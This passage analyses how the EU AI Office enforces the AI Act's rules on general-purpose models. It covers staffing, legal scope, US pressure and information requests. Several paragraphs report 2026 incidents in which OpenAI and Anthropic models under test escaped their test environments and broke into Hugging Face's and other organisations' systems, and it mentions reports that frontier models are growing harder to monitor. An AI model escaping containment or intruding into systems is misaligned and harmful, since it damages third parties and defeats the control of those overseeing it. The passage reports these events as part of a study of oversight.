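So far the Office has not narrowed its work much. In August it questioned developers of the most advanced models about security and more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It could do both because most of the work falls to the companies, which have to answer the questions. Officials will find it harder to choose between the two areas once they have to decide which replies to pursue.

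### Whether the Office can check what companies tell it

Even a well-chosen case will achieve little if officials have to take the company's word for the facts. Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council of EU heads of state and government. Two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, such as their computing use and evaluation results.

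The threshold for the stricter rules is based on the computing used to train a model, and the provider calculates that figure. If it reports a figure just below the threshold, those rules may not apply to its model. An official who doubts the figure needs either training records or the expertise to estimate it independently.

Evaluation results can mislead even when a company reports them truthfully. A model may fail a hacking test because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, and the surest way to check for this is to run a better test.

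The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos shows how much the Commission needed its new power to demand access to models. At a European Parliament committee debate about Mythos on 6 May 2026, two political groups complained that Anthropic had refused to take part, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model when talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that stage, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

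More staff would probably not have shortened that wait, because the Commission had no legal power to insist. The AI Safety unit's ability to make good use of compulsory access is still untested, because the Commission has not announced a formal evaluation of any model.

The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence for the letter's complaint. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week earlier and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that almost everything known about the incident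 came from the company responsible.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is modest evidence of expertise, because officials had to understand the documents well enough to see what was missing. But they still had to ask the same companies for the rest, whereas the letter's signatories want independent verification.

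### Whether staff, law or politics is the main limit

The Commission did not yet have its formal powers when the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so more staff would not have let it use them. It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The New York Times reported in September that this exemption left the incident in a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a test environment, and lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption put testing outside the Act.

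The Digital SME Alliance answers this objection by pointing out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. A second reply comes from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

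The first reply seems stronger for Sol, because the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes only research models that have not reached the market. A court might still treat the test itself as exempt research, even though the model was on sale. The Commission would have to rely on the second reply for an unreleased model, and that reply requires a looser reading of the law.

The lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit, and possibly the Court of Justice, have to settle this question, so more engineers would not resolve it. An unclear law still makes a staff shortage worse, because lawyers spend longer on a case when they first have to establish that the rules apply.

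Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

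The officials were describing their own contacts with the companies, so their account is probably more reliable. But it doesn't answer Benifei's wider criticism. The Commission heard about the incidents from the companies, and nothing in the officials' account suggests that the Office would have found out on its own who was responsible.

Voss has widened his criticism beyond staff numbers. In autumn 2026, after the hacking incidents, he said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report. He was criticizing a Commission led by an ally, Ursula von der Leyen, who belongs to the same German party.

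The timing of the Commission's response partly supports him. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, more than eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Some of that time passed before the powers took effect. The rest could be due to the Commission's stated policy of trying dialogue first, since even a much larger office might have waited for the companies to provide documents voluntarily. But it could also be due to a shortage of staff to read those documents.

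American pressure gives the Commission another reason to move cautiously. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and The Next Web reports that he threatened "substantial" tariffs. McNamara told Bertuzzi that the US administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The risk is hard to avoid because seven of the eight large companies Soares names in connection with the Code of Practice are American.

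None of this is direct evidence that American pressure has delayed a case under the AI Act. The Commission announced the Google fine despite the likely reaction, and Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. But asking American companies for information is much less provocative than fining them, so the Commission has yet to face the hardest political decision, which is whether to fine one under the Act.

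The main limit in the summer's cases appears to be legal. The Commission lacked the power to require access to Mythos or to open a formal case in July, and it still has to show that the Act covers the break-ins. Staffing will probably matter more if the Commission shows that it does and then has to evaluate models and defend its findings.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. The date of 29 August given in some reports is too late, because Virkkunen said in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

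The security questions went to some but not all developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been talking closely with some providers for months. She wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Constantin adds that the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

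The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, so dialogue alone had not worked for these companies. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year by then.

The later requests, about the hacking incidents, had been sent by 9 October. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

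Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal evaluation, corrective measure or fine against a GPAI provider.

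The lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence that the Office is too small, because the procedure takes time and the larger DSA team imposed no fines in its first year either. The lack of an evaluation is harder to interpret. Requests for documents normally come first, so even a well-staffed office might have reached only this stage by December, but an office with too few engineers to test a model would have the same record.

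The Office's actions so far suggest that it is not too small to act at all. Within about three weeks of gaining its powers, it had questioned leading developers about security and more than 30 companies about copyright. But requests for information are among the least demanding of its formal steps, and the replies create more work later. In early December officials were still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, though they were not necessarily falling behind, because the Commission had asked for more information only in November.

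The signatories of the November letter want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. If the Commission opens the two investigations, lawyers will have to argue that the Act covers the incidents, and engineers will have to judge whether the companies' test environments were secure enough. Most of these lawyers and engineers would probably come from the two enforcement units, which also have to deal with the copyright replies.
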